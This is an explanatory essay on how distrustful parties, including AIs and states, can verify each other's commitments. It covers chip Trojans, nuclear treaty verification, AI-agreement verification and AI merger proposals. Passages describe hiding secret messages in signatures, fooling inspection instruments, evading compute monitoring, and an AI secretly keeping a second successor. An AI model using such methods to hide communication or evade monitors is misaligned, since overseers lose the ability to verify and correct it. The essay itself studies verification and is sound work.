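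IRIS can therefore detect large additions but not small ones. Many Trojans need a trigger, which adds to their size. Ordinary testing might reveal a Trojan that was always active, so a careful cheat would keep it inactive until the chip received a secret number. Testing won't find a 64-bit number by chance, since trying every possibility at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. But recognising the number takes more than 100 gates, or over 400 transistors, and infrared imaging may reveal a group that large. Flashbots suggests designing chips so that any effective Trojan has to be big, for instance by spreading each calculation over more gates. Nobody has yet proved a minimum size that would make the method reliable.

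Infrared imaging also conflicts with some defences against physical attack, because it needs a clear view of the back of the chip and so rules out some coatings and meshes that would reveal tampering. If someone adds these after the inspection, a later inspector can see that they are in place but can't see the chip underneath. Bill would then have to trust whoever added them.

### Why a clean sample doesn't clear Rose's chip

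The most thorough examination destroys the chip, so Bill can examine only a sample. Suppose a factory delivers 1,000 chips, 10 of them contain a Trojan, and Bill destroys 100 at random. Each altered chip has a 90% chance of escaping, so the chance that all 10 escape is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, which leaves Bill a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the examination detects an altered chip only 37 times in 40, his chance falls to about 62%. Even with perfect examination, he would have to destroy about 260 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one.

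If Bill finds no altered chips, he has some evidence about the rest of the batch, but he knows only that the 100 chips destroyed by the inspection were clean. Rose needs only one altered chip to deceive him. If the batch contains just one, it has a 90% chance of not being inspected, and if her accomplice at the factory has told her its serial number, she can find it and put it in her machine.

Bill can guard against this by having the chip for Rose's machine drawn at random from the 900 that are left. If the accomplice alters only a few chips, Rose will probably get a clean one, and if he alters many, Bill will probably find one in the sample. Whatever number he alters, the chance that the sample is clean and Rose still gets an altered chip is below 0.4%, provided Bill recognises every altered chip he examines. To draw fairly, Bill and Rose can each choose a secret random number, exchange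 hash commitments, reveal the numbers and use their sum to select the chip.

Flashbots builds a larger scheme on the same idea. Sellers register every chip publicly, and random draws decide who inspects each chip, which chips a second inspector examines, and which buyer receives each one. A factory then can't aim a Trojan at a particular buyer, and a second inspector may expose a lazy or bribed first one. The scheme assumes an inspection method that leaves the chip working, which is its least developed part.

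Destructive inspection also makes the inspector's findings hard to check. If Bill claims that a chip he destroyed contained a Trojan, Rose can't examine it again, and his photographs might show some other chip. The two sides would have to watch the examination together or agree on a laboratory beforehand. The random draw also doesn't protect Bill if Rose later swaps or attacks the chip chosen for the machine, so he needs another safeguard against that.

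### Keys that the factory has copied

Inspecting a chip cannot reveal whether someone copied its private key during manufacturing. Many manufacturers generate the key on another computer and then write it into the chip, for example by burning tiny fuses. Anyone who handles the key along the way can keep a copy, and doing so leaves the chip unchanged. If Rose had a copy, she could forge the chip's reports, and Bill would find no fault in the chip even if he photographed every layer.

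A chip can avoid this by generating the private key itself. Electrical noise inside the chip supplies random numbers, and the designers can connect the key's storage so that only the random number generator can write to it. Since the key never exists outside the chip, nobody along the way gets a chance to copy it. Flashbots recommends waiting to generate the key until inspection or until the chip reaches its operator, so that people who handled the chip earlier had no key to steal.

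A dishonest factory now has to tamper with the chip, which at least gives Bill something to look for. The obvious target is the random number generator. Flashbots suggests sampling its output to check its distribution, but this catches only crude tampering. A generator could calculate its numbers from a secret the factory knows, and with good cryptography those numbers would pass every practical statistical test. Bill therefore needs to inspect the circuit as well, but OpenTitan's source of randomness is one of the parts lowRISC lists as proprietary.

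A circuit called a physical unclonable function derives a key from variations in the chip's silicon. The key is different in every chip because no factory can make two exactly alike. But it exists as soon as the factory finishes the chip, and someone there might extract it before the chip's protections are in place. Flashbots favours combining this key with one created later, so that an attacker would have to obtain both.

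Bill also has to know which public key belongs to the chip. If Rose takes the chip home before it generates its key, she can generate a pair of keys on her laptop and give him that public key instead. A factory that writes keys into its chips can list the public keys, but then Bill has to trust the factory again. If the chip generates its key later, Bill or a witness he trusts can be present to record the public key.

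## Who can inspect when neither side trusts the other's equipment?

To settle some of his doubts about Rose's machine, Bill has to send someone to inspect it with instruments. Rose has to worry that instruments supplied by Bill will also copy her secrets, while Bill has to worry that instruments supplied by Rose will show whatever result suits her. Weapons laboratories have worked on the same problem since the early 1970s, because a state may let inspectors confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead but not let them learn how it works.

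Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, describe two checks on any inspection instrument. The host, the party under inspection, must certify the instrument by confirming that it reveals nothing beyond the agreed result. The inspector must authenticate it by confirming that it works as designed and that the result comes from a real measurement. The inspector must repeat this at every visit, even if the two sides developed the instrument together, because it usually stays with the host between visits.

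A Princeton researcher warns in *Vintage Apple computer system* (Princeton Engineering, 2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the instrument and controls the site can make "a machine that always gives you a green light". An inspector would therefore want to take the instrument apart after using it, but by then it may have recorded the host's secrets, so the host will want to keep it.

### Seismic stations on Soviet soil

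In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on seismic stations to monitor Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The instruments would sit in boreholes on Soviet territory and send their readings to the United States. According to Simmons in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the United States had to know that nobody had altered or invented the readings, and the Soviet Union had to be able to read every message, since an encrypted one might contain more than seismic data.

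With the cryptography of the time, creating and checking a message's authentication code required the same secret key. The Soviet Union needed the key to tell what the code contained, but having it would also let it forge messages. In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a much shorter code calculated from the readings and a secret key. After the transmission, the United States would hand over that key and use a new one for the next message. The Soviet Union could then recalculate the code and confirm that it contained nothing else. To hide something in the code, the United States would have needed a key that turned the genuine readings into the code it wanted. Finding one is the same hard problem the Soviet Union would have had to solve to forge a reading.

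The Soviet Union still had to trust each message until its key arrived. Shorter messages, each with its own key, could reduce the wait to little more than the round-trip delay of a satellite link.

Digital signatures remove the wait, because the key that checks a signature can't create one. The station would keep its private key in a package that erased the key if anyone tampered with the package, and the Soviet Union would have the public key from the start. It could check each message before letting it leave the country. Every message would include the station's number, the time and a serial number, so the Soviet Union couldn't record the messages from a quiet day and send them again after a test.

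This is enough if the United States only wants to convince itself, for instance before leaving the treaty. If it wants to convince the United Nations, the Soviet Union can reply that the Americans hold the private key and forged the evidence. Simmons proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and an arbiter each build a signing device with its own key. The readings would pass through all three devices, and a message would count only if all three signatures were valid. Sandia had also considered combining the three parties' secrets into one key, but dropped the idea because of practical difficulties over trust in the equipment.

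*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* presents the chain of devices as the complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Unless all the parties collude on a forgery, those left out can detect it. If everyone else conspires against the United States, it can still tell whether a message is genuine, but it can no longer prove this to outsiders.

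These claims hold only if cheats can attack nothing but the data, an assumption the paper states. A valid set of signatures doesn't show that the sensor measured what it should have. The keys are also in the host's ground, as exposed to physical attack as the keys in Rose's chips. But each party builds its own device, so the host would have to break into two devices of unfamiliar design to forge a message.

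Signatures became the accepted way to authenticate monitoring data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, also from Sandia, recommends public-key methods at all critical stations of the international monitoring system. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes a device that would also let the host remove sensitive parts of the data while the monitor could still trust the rest.

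### Messages hidden in signatures

A host who can read a message may still miss some of what it conveys. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed that a signature can carry a second, secret message. Many signature schemes allow a large number of valid signatures for the same text, and the signer is supposed to pick one at random. A signer who instead picks according to a code agreed with the receiver can send information that way, while the host sees only a valid signature on the text it expected.

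Simmons analyzed two signature schemes in which the hidden message could be as long as the open one. Detecting the hidden message was as hard as breaking the scheme. Another cryptographer broke one of the schemes within a week of Simmons's talk, but the hidden channel doesn't depend on that scheme.

The discovery came out of a plan that the United States was considering in 1978, according to Simmons (1998), *The history of subliminal channels*. The plan would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. It needed messages whose signatures the Soviet Union could check and the United States couldn't forge. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, so ten bits hidden in a signature could have revealed which of the 1,000 silos held a particular missile.

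Any device of Bill's that sends random-looking numbers out of Rose's building could be leaking information, even if she can read all the accompanying text. She can insist on a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each text, and on sending messages at fixed times so that their timing reveals nothing.

### A red light or a green light

The host and the inspector can both read all the seismic data, because neither side needs to hide it from the other. The host does need to hide radiation measurements of a warhead, because they can reveal how much plutonium or uranium it contains and how the designers arranged the material. Since the early 1990s, laboratories have proposed information barriers, which are detectors with a computer that analyses the measurements and shows only whether the object passed. Kütt and Glaser (2019) found in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation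 measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after thirty years of research no such system had satisfied both a host and an inspector.

Some barriers test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Glaser and colleagues point out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. Other barriers compare the object with a template recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as real. Inspectors can obtain such a warhead by choosing a deployed missile at random and watching the host remove its warhead. But the template is secret, and the instrument has to store it.

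Most of these instruments also grew complicated. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. To rule out a hidden switch, an inspector would have had to examine millions of transistors and lines of commercial software that the supplier kept secret.

Kütt and Glaser instead built their instrument around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. The instrument's software takes up only about 4,000 bytes, so both sides could read it line by line.

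The processor's age is a second reason to trust it. Anyone who planted a flaw in a 6502 in the 1970s would have had to foresee its use in warhead inspections and make the flaw defeat an instrument nobody had yet thought of. The flaw would also have had to go unnoticed since then in one of the world's most closely studied chips.

The instrument counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the count M in each group with the template's count T by calculating

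χ² = Σ (M − T)²/T.

If the object matches the template and chance is the only source of difference, each of the 12 terms should average about 1, for a total of about 12. A different object gives a much larger total. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and measured the pair another 150 times. The results fell into two clearly separate groups. They set the pass/fail threshold at 100, which they describe as arbitrary, since the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate it. Because they used laboratory sources, they have shown that the old processor can do the calculation but have not yet shown that the instrument can recognise a warhead.

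The argument from age also requires that the particular chip in the instrument be old. A manufacturer still makes 6502s, so a host could supply a new one with added circuitry and say it is old. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming the chip's age or using X-ray microscopy to compare the chip with the known circuit. That should be much easier than checking a modern chip, since the 6502's features are about 60 times as wide as those of a 130 nm process. The argument doesn't apply to the two circuit cards the team designed to connect the detector. The cards' designs are public, but somebody still has to check the finished cards.

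Like Basilisk, such a computer could compare two short program texts for Bill and Rose, but could not run a large neural network.

### Comparing objects without measuring them

Glaser and colleagues proposed a way to avoid recording the secret, which they illustrate with marbles. Suppose Rose has two bags of 30 marbles and wants to prove to Bill that the bags hold equal numbers without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bill chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that they match. Rose then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If those buckets held 412 marbles each, Bill counts 442 in both. He knows that the bags matched, but he can't work out that each held 30 because he never learned how many marbles were already in the buckets.

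If the bags held 30 and 27, Rose could hide the difference by starting with three extra marbles in one bucket. This works only if Bill leaves that pair uncounted, and the chance of that is 1 in 10.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston developed the idea for warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead onto a set of detectors, which would normally record a picture of the warhead's interior. Before the inspection, the host privately loads the detectors with the negative of that picture. Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,200 counts. The host loads 400 where it expects 800 behind a thin part of the warhead, and 700 where it expects 500 behind a dense part. After the exposure, every detector shows about 1,200, the same count that unloaded detectors would record with no warhead in the beam.

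Even the random variation in the counts must not reveal anything. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the host could load exactly 400 every time, the final count would have a variance of 800, and an inspector who saw many repetitions could work out the secret number from the spread. But the host loads the detectors with neutrons too, so the loaded count also varies, around a mean of 400. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the final count has a mean and variance of 1,200 wherever the detector stands.

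A cheating host could make a negative of a fake warhead, so that the fake would also give a flat picture. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under inspection. If the host has prepared one real negative and one fake one, there is a 50% chance that the fake negative is paired with the fake warhead. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds, when a cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of remaining undetected. A mismatch also puts the host at risk, because the picture is no longer flat and the differences may reveal something about the real warhead.

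Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated the odds for ten objects. If nine are fakes, there is a 10% chance that the draw pairs every object in the host's favor. If the test also misses a wrong pairing 10% of the time, the host's chance of passing rises to 19% (10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%). Bill needed a test that no more than about 17% of cheats could pass. One round narrowly misses that limit, but a second round with a new draw would bring the host's chance below 4%.

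Philippe and colleagues also tested the method, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel arranged under a cover in place of a warhead. Their detectors contain no electronics for a host to alter or an inspector to misuse. They hold droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, and a camera counts the bubbles. An identical arrangement of cubes produced a uniform image, within the expected variation. The team also tried four fakes. The detectors clearly revealed a mirror image of the arrangement, an added steel cube and a missing steel cube. In the fourth fake, aluminium replaced one steel cube, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as they measured only 1.3% of the time. The team recommended repeated tests or a stricter threshold for changes that small.

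The experiment used one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, another group tested a different design, which sends a beam through the warhead and a secret filter together. Inspectors can learn the combined mass, but if the filter contains one or two kilograms of plutonium, they can't infer anything useful about the warhead from it.

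Both designs show only that two objects are alike, so if the reference warhead is a fake, every matching fake will pass. The inspectors have to obtain one genuine warhead and make sure nobody replaces it.

### Seals, custody and random choice

A seal should make it impossible to open and reclose a box without leaving a trace, though it doesn't stop anyone from opening the box. Simmons describes sealed packets of codes that American military units used to authenticate orders. The packets showed whether anyone had opened them, so a unit that could produce an unopened packet had good evidence that it hadn't seen the code inside. For a seal to help Bill, Rose must also be unable to copy it. He needs to record its individual marks when he applies it, keep that record away from her, and examine the seal again when he returns.

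Seals protect an object only after somebody applies them. Before that, Bill needs continuous custody, which means people or cameras he trusts have watched the object from a time when he knew it was genuine. If a warhead goes unobserved for one night, the inspector has only the host's word that the object is a warhead. Custody is expensive and intrusive, so a good procedure needs little of it. In the design by Philippe and colleagues, the host prepares the negatives using other warheads and never has to borrow the reference. They assume the parties have already agreed on how to guard the reference, so their experiment leaves out a difficult part of the problem.

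Instruments are easier to protect than warheads, because the parties can make several and choose among them at random. Suppose Rose supplies ten instruments that she says are identical. Bill picks one at random for the inspection and takes the other nine home to dismantle. He never needs to open the instrument that recorded her secrets, so she can keep or destroy it afterwards. Philippe and colleagues use this method for their detectors, which lets the inspector choose which ones to use and take the rest away to check.

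If Rose alters one instrument in ten, Bill has a 10% chance of drawing it. If she alters more, he will have at least one altered instrument among the nine at home. More generally, if she alters k of them and Bill recognises each altered instrument with probability d, she succeeds with probability

(k/10)(1 − d)ᵏ⁻¹.

When d is at least one half, Rose's chance of success is never more than 10%. But if d is only 0.1, she can alter all ten and succeed 39% of the time. Random choice is therefore no substitute for being able to recognise a bad instrument. The draw must also be one neither side can steer, such as the exchange of hash commitments Bill and Rose used to pick a chip.

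If Bill supplies the ten instruments, Rose worries that they contain hidden transmitters or memory. She should then dismantle a random selection herself and keep the one Bill used.

### Auditors who belong to neither side

Bill and Rose could also ask an outsider to inspect both of them. Like an information barrier, the outsider would see Rose's secrets but tell Bill only whether she had passed. This works only if Bill believes the verdict and Rose believes the outsider will keep her secrets.

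An auditor is independent only if they would gain from neither verdict and Rose can't end their income, access or career over a bad report. The auditor must also choose what to examine, use instruments that Rose didn't supply, and be free to give Bill the result without her approval.

Few auditors meet all these conditions, so Bill may prefer to appoint n auditors and accept Rose if at least k approve. Suppose there are five, each with a 20% chance of approving a cheat through bribery or error and a 10% chance of rejecting an honest party. If they fail independently, the results are as follows.

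| Approvals Bill requires, out of five | Chance that a cheat gets them | Chance that an honest party gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 6% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring three or four approvals would suit Bill. If he required all five, a single hostile or careless auditor could ruin an honest deal. Simmons's chain of signing devices resembles the last row, because a forger needs every key.

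As with reports from several manufacturers, adding auditors helps less if they tend to fail together, for example because one government can pressure all five or because they use the same faulty instrument. More auditors also mean more people who might reveal Rose's secrets.

The row with one approval covers the case where Rose hires the auditors herself, commissions five audits and shows Bill only the most favourable. Even though each auditor would catch her 80% of the time, she has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report. Bill should therefore ask for the names of all the auditors in advance and for every report they write. Rose can still pay for the audits by putting a fixed sum into a fund, provided a random draw assigns the auditors. They then have no reason to please her in the hope of being rehired.

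Even an honest auditor may miss a great deal when inspecting Rose's building. If she chooses the date, she can load the published program that morning and replace it that evening. If she provides the list of machines, she can leave out the one that controls her assets, and the auditor won't find it by checking every machine on the list.

### What AI agreements could borrow

Two studies from 2025 examine how states could verify agreements about AI, using the experience of arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, and draws on 18 interviews with experts. It divides verification into two tasks. The verifier must check that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and that the state has no undeclared computing. The second task corresponds to Bill's worry about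 the machine that Rose leaves off her list.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could show compliance on its own if states built it fully, and the layers together would compensate for each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are already common, but there are unsolved technical problems and severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers |
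| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | States could add them to existing chips, but the taps and the methods of analysis need development |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total computing, and secured chips check whether the declared work accounts for it | States could add them to existing chips, but technical problems remain, and the checks probably need a separate trusted cluster |
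| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to use, but the effect depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Fairly simple and already familiar, but the effect depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Already familiar and possible without the other side's consent, but the effect is unclear |

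States could use the layers that rely on people almost immediately, although nobody knows how well they would work. The layers that rely on hardware could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until research advances considerably. The six layers are also not fully independent, because a workforce too loyal or too frightened to report a violation will probably also conceal it in interviews.

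Some of the borehole's problems return here. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have difficulty verifying intelligence findings, just as the United Nations would have had difficulty with a message that only the Americans could sign. The network taps need both certification and authentication because they would handle a state's most valuable models and data. Baker and colleagues also borrow a rule from nuclear non-proliferation, under which refusing to cooperate can itself count as a violation. Bill could then treat Rose's refusal as a violation without having to guess her reason, though it might still be innocent.

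Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote the second study, *Verification for International AI Governance*, at Oxford. They are encouraged by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which became possible partly because negotiators had found new ways to verify it. They think states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, and agreements to share knowledge or chips if the sharing state can tolerate the risk of misuse. States can't yet verify rules about the computations in each other's data centres, but Harack and colleagues think they could after five years of serious effort. They are less sure about verifying agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies, and they expect verification of rules for AI weapons to remain limited.

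The two studies differ on how much computing an agreement has to cover. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which lets states leave smaller activities alone. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small data centres, so inspectors would have to cover those too. Neither approach would catch Rose if she ran a short program on one undeclared computer to decide whether to hand over her cap, because meters and taps are suited to violations that take a lot of computing.

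Harack and colleagues describe a scheme for checking compliance with rules about data centres. It would combine simple verification hardware in each centre with a separate data centre that both sides had verified. The separate centre would act as an information barrier, running computations on confidential material while keeping it private. Rose would have to be sure that none of her models or data could leak out of it, and Bill would have to be sure that its results were true.

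## Can two parties build a machine that both trust?

Most of the methods so far start with a machine that one party already owns. In joint construction, Bill and Rose could instead build a new one together, each watching every step, then give it the caps and let it decide what to do with them.

The idea developed in 2008 and 2009 in discussions about AI on the mailing list SL4 and the forum LessWrong. Tim Freeman proposed it as a way for an AI to prove which program it runs. Suppose Rose is an AI. She and Bill watch the construction of a new machine that runs her published program. She then gives the new machine everything she owns and shuts down. Bill no longer needs to know what the old Rose was running, because the old Rose controls nothing.

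In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and staff pursue their own interests. Two AIs could avoid those too by creating a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their information and assets. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what an existing AI is running.

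In 2009 Dai pointed out that Freeman's procedure could also produce such a merger. Bill and Rose would agree on a program, build one machine to run it, transfer their assets to it, and then shut down.

### Why a new machine might be easier to check

Dai's 2008 message doesn't argue for this step, but a reasonable argument exists. Bill didn't see how Rose's existing machine was built or used, and she controls the building it stands in, so he has to rule out every place where she could have hidden a second program. With a new machine, he sees each part go in and can refuse any part he doesn't understand. Neither party is ever alone with the finished machine, so Rose has no chance to attach the equipment that defeated TEEs in 2025. Since both sides know the program, the machine also doesn't need a secret key to prove what it runs.

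A participant in the online discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* adds that joint construction puts the parties in equal positions. When Bill inspects Rose's system, she controls the surroundings, has a motive to deceive him, and risks exposing her secrets. If they build the machine together on neutral ground, they have equally little control over the site and equally little to lose to spies.

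Another participant objected that trusting the new machine poses the original problem again. This is partly right, since Bill still has to know that a piece of hardware runs a piece of code. But he can now inspect the hardware, and he helps choose both the hardware and the code.

### The same outcomes as reading source code

Participants in the LessWrong discussion compared merging with games between programs that read each other. In their model of a merger between two players, each player submits a plan for both players' moves, plus a fallback move for himself. If the two plans are identical, the joint machine carries out the plan. Otherwise, each player makes his fallback move.

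In the cap game, suppose Bill and Rose both hand in the plan "both caps change hands" with the fallback "keep my cap". The plans match and each gets 3. If Rose hands in any other plan, Bill keeps his cap and she gets at most 1. Bill is in the same position, so neither has a reason to deviate.

Other plans work as well. Suppose the machine tosses a coin, swapping the caps on heads and giving Rose both on tails. Bill then averages 1.5 and Rose 4. This is also an equilibrium, because Bill would get only 1 by refusing. A plan that always gave Rose both caps would fail, since Bill would get 0 and could do better by keeping his cap.

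An outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if it gives each player at least his security level, the minimum he can guarantee on his own, as in Tennenholtz's result on program equilibria. No equilibrium can give a player less, because he could always ignore the agreement and play safe. To support any outcome that meets this condition, both players hand in a plan for it, with a fallback that holds the other player down to his security level. The same argument works for programs that read each other, so the participants concluded that the two methods support exactly the same outcomes.

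The proof needs players who can randomise. Suppose Bill and Rose each show one side of a coin, and Bill wins if the sides match. If Bill has to fix his move in advance, he can't guarantee a win. But if Rose's fallback is also a fixed move, he can match it and win. This leaves a gap between what Bill can guarantee himself, a loss, and what Rose can hold him to, a win. By the minimax theorem, the gap disappears when both can randomise. The participants couldn't settle which outcomes in the gap can be reached by programs when players can't randomise.

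Plans that use a coin toss are slightly easier to carry out with a joint machine, because it can toss the coin itself. Two separate programs would need a random draw that neither side can influence, like the one used to choose a chip.

Dai also had an informal reason to expect the equivalence. AIs that knew each other's source code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and machines running the same procedure can be regarded as a single machine spread over several places. The equivalence concerns only what the two methods could achieve if they worked, and Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology would exist.

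### Agreeing on what to build

Joint construction can enforce an agreement, but Bill and Rose still have to reach one. When critics raised this, Dai replied that he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining.

Under Dai's original rule, the joint machine maximises a weighted average of the payoffs, w times Bill's plus 1 − w times Rose's, and the choice of w can determine whether both parties join. A swap scores 3 whatever w is, while giving Bill both caps scores 5w. If w is above 0.6, the machine gives Bill both caps and leaves Rose with 0, so she would do better to stay out and keep her own cap. If w is below 0.4, it gives Rose both, and Bill has the same reason to refuse. Dai later turned to cooperative game theory, which studies how parties who can make binding agreements divide the gains, because only a cooperative solution gives each AI enough reason to merge.

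Weighted averages also split some goods badly. If Bill and Rose have a dollar to divide and care only about how much they get, a weight of 0.51 on Bill gives him the whole dollar. With equal weights, every split scores the same. In a later discussion, one participant suggested that the parties bargain over a lottery that picks the weights. An even lottery would give each of them 50 cents on average.

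Some parties may not be free to merge. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that AIs will cooperate much more easily than people do, for example by merging, but notes that this can conflict with human control. If Rose's makers can shut her down or change how she works, she seemingly can't merge with an AI that lacks the same controls. Bill would not want to put his assets in a machine that her makers could shut down, and her makers would not want to give up that control.

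Bill and Rose can avoid many of these difficulties by building a machine for a single deal. It could hold two caps, swap them and do nothing else. Neither party would have to shut down. Such a machine would also suit companies and states, which can't merge their goals the way Dai imagined.

### Who hands over first?

If Bill puts his cap into the finished machine first, Rose might walk away and leave him with nothing. Dai proposed programming the machine so that neither party loses by going first. If only one of them has transferred their assets, the machine acts exactly as that person would have acted alone. It carries out the agreement only when both have transferred.

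In the cap game, the machine would hold Bill's cap until Rose's red cap arrived. If Rose withheld hers, each would end up with their own cap and a payoff of 1. If she handed it over, each would get 3. Transferring a cap therefore never leaves either of them worse off, and both gain if both transfer.

Dai's answer works less well for assets that lose their value during the transfer. A state that gives up its army may be attacked before the joint machine can use that army to defend the state. Some participants therefore preferred a gradual transfer, much like Schelling's instalments. But some assets, such as a licence or an obligation to somebody outside the deal, can't be divided.

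The order of shutting down creates a similar problem, which one participant likened to two people on the telephone agreeing to hang up on the count of three. A participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* argued that the originals needn't shut down, because the better-equipped successor would outcompete them. This assumes that the originals have handed over most of what they own. Another participant pointed out that Rose could keep her original running or secretly build a second successor that serves only her.

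Stiennon's objection to published programs in *Proof of Collusion* also applies here, because jointly building the machine that runs a cooperative program doesn't bind Rose if she keeps her important assets elsewhere.

How much the held-back assets matter depends on the deal. If Bill wants the red cap, he only has to see it arrive, and what else Rose owns doesn't matter. If he wants her never to build weapons, the joint machine can guarantee this only for the factories she gave it. Rose could break the deal with a hidden factory even if the machine worked correctly, and Bill can't find such a factory by watching the construction site.

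### What watching can miss

Two parties who build a machine together still have to get the parts from somewhere, and watching the assembly wouldn't reveal a chip with a hardware Trojan. The discussions of 2008 and 2009 mostly leave this problem out. Stiennon suggests that an AI could prove which program it runs by combining TEEs, a secure start-up process, audits of chip factories and checkable proofs about chip designs. Bill and Rose would need at least the factory audits and design proofs for their parts. They could also reduce the risk of using a compromised chip by buying more parts than they need and choosing among them at random.

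They could also put two processors in the machine, one from each party, and build it to swap the caps only when both processors authorize it. Rose could then use a rigged processor to block the swap but not to steal Bill's cap. Blocking would leave her with 1 instead of 3, so she would have little reason to do it. The connection between the processors and the lock on the caps would need to be simple enough for both parties to inspect by eye.

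Even if the machine itself is perfect, someone may have secretly arranged something outside it that will interfere with it. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, describes this problem for AIs that redesign themselves to be easy to read. Bill could study every part of such an AI and still not know whether it had secretly changed something outside itself beforehand. Similarly, Rose might already have paid someone to steal the caps from the joint machine a week after the swap. Building on a site that neither party has visited makes traps there less likely, but it doesn't prevent arrangements made elsewhere. Leskelä thinks it impossibly strict to demand that parties hide nothing relevant, because even tiny differences in what they know could matter.

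Differences in ability are harder to deal with. If Rose is a much better engineer than Bill, she may propose a design with a flaw he can't see even when he has the whole plan. Leskelä expects AIs with different histories and specialities to have such blind spots. A participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* replied with the example of airport security. The people who design a checkpoint needn't be cleverer than every smuggler, as long as smuggling is hard enough that an honest trip is the better choice. This is only partly reassuring, because airport staff know roughly what they are looking for and a mistake is rarely disastrous for them.

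Bill's better defence is his right to refuse. He can insist on a machine simple enough for him to understand completely, as Kütt and Glaser did with their 1970s processor. But a simple machine can carry out only simple agreements. Leskelä says that automatic commitment devices in general probably can't represent most interesting contracts, and that they cope badly with events their builders didn't foresee. Her example is nuclear deterrence, where unusual weather has contributed to mistaken near-launches.

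### A machine that only judges

Leskelä also considers a joint machine that would leave the parties' assets where they are. AIs that can't understand each other would together build a far more capable system to act as an arbitrator. It would examine a party that wants to make a commitment and judge whether the party means it. It would have no power to punish anyone and probably no other goals. If several AIs of similar ability build it, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased it.

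Bill and Rose might accept such an arbitrator more readily than a merger, since they would keep their caps and independence. But it would judge only Rose's intentions. Bill would still need to know that the Rose it examined is the one who controls the red cap, and that she won't change her mind or her code afterwards.

Nobody knows how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be than the parties. Leskelä points out that researchers, with billions of neurons of their own, spent years trying to simulate the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still couldn't explain most of what it does. An arbitrator might therefore have to rely partly on indirect signs, such as a party's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It would be more like a very experienced judge than a proof checker, and Bill could not check its reasoning.

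The requirements also conflict. Bill can trust a machine that swaps caps because he understands all of it, but the arbitrator is useful only if its judgments draw on things he doesn't understand. Watching it being built would let him confirm that Rose added nothing unexpected, but not that its judgments are right.

Leskelä's main doubt is whether the gains from cooperation would cover the cost of the arbitrator. The arbitrator has to stay well ahead of the parties it judges, so it must grow as they do, and they have to pay for it out of those gains. In the cap game, cooperation raises the combined payoff from 2 to 6, so an arbitrator that cost 1,000 points to build would need 250 such deals to break even, before any running costs. She adds that the expense might be temporary, because once the parties have made their most valuable commitments, they may have settled into a cooperative arrangement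 that no longer needs an arbitrator.

She suggests chains of existing trust as an alternative that might take fewer resources. If Bill can read a third AI because they share many components, and that AI knows Rose well from past dealings, it can vouch for each of them to the other. This works only where such links exist.

Any method that needs both sides' help works better for promises than for threats. Leskelä observes that a target who must go through a burdensome process to verify a threat may decline to listen. Rose would gladly watch Bill build a machine that will give her a cap, but she has no reason to watch him build one designed to punish her.

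### Being there

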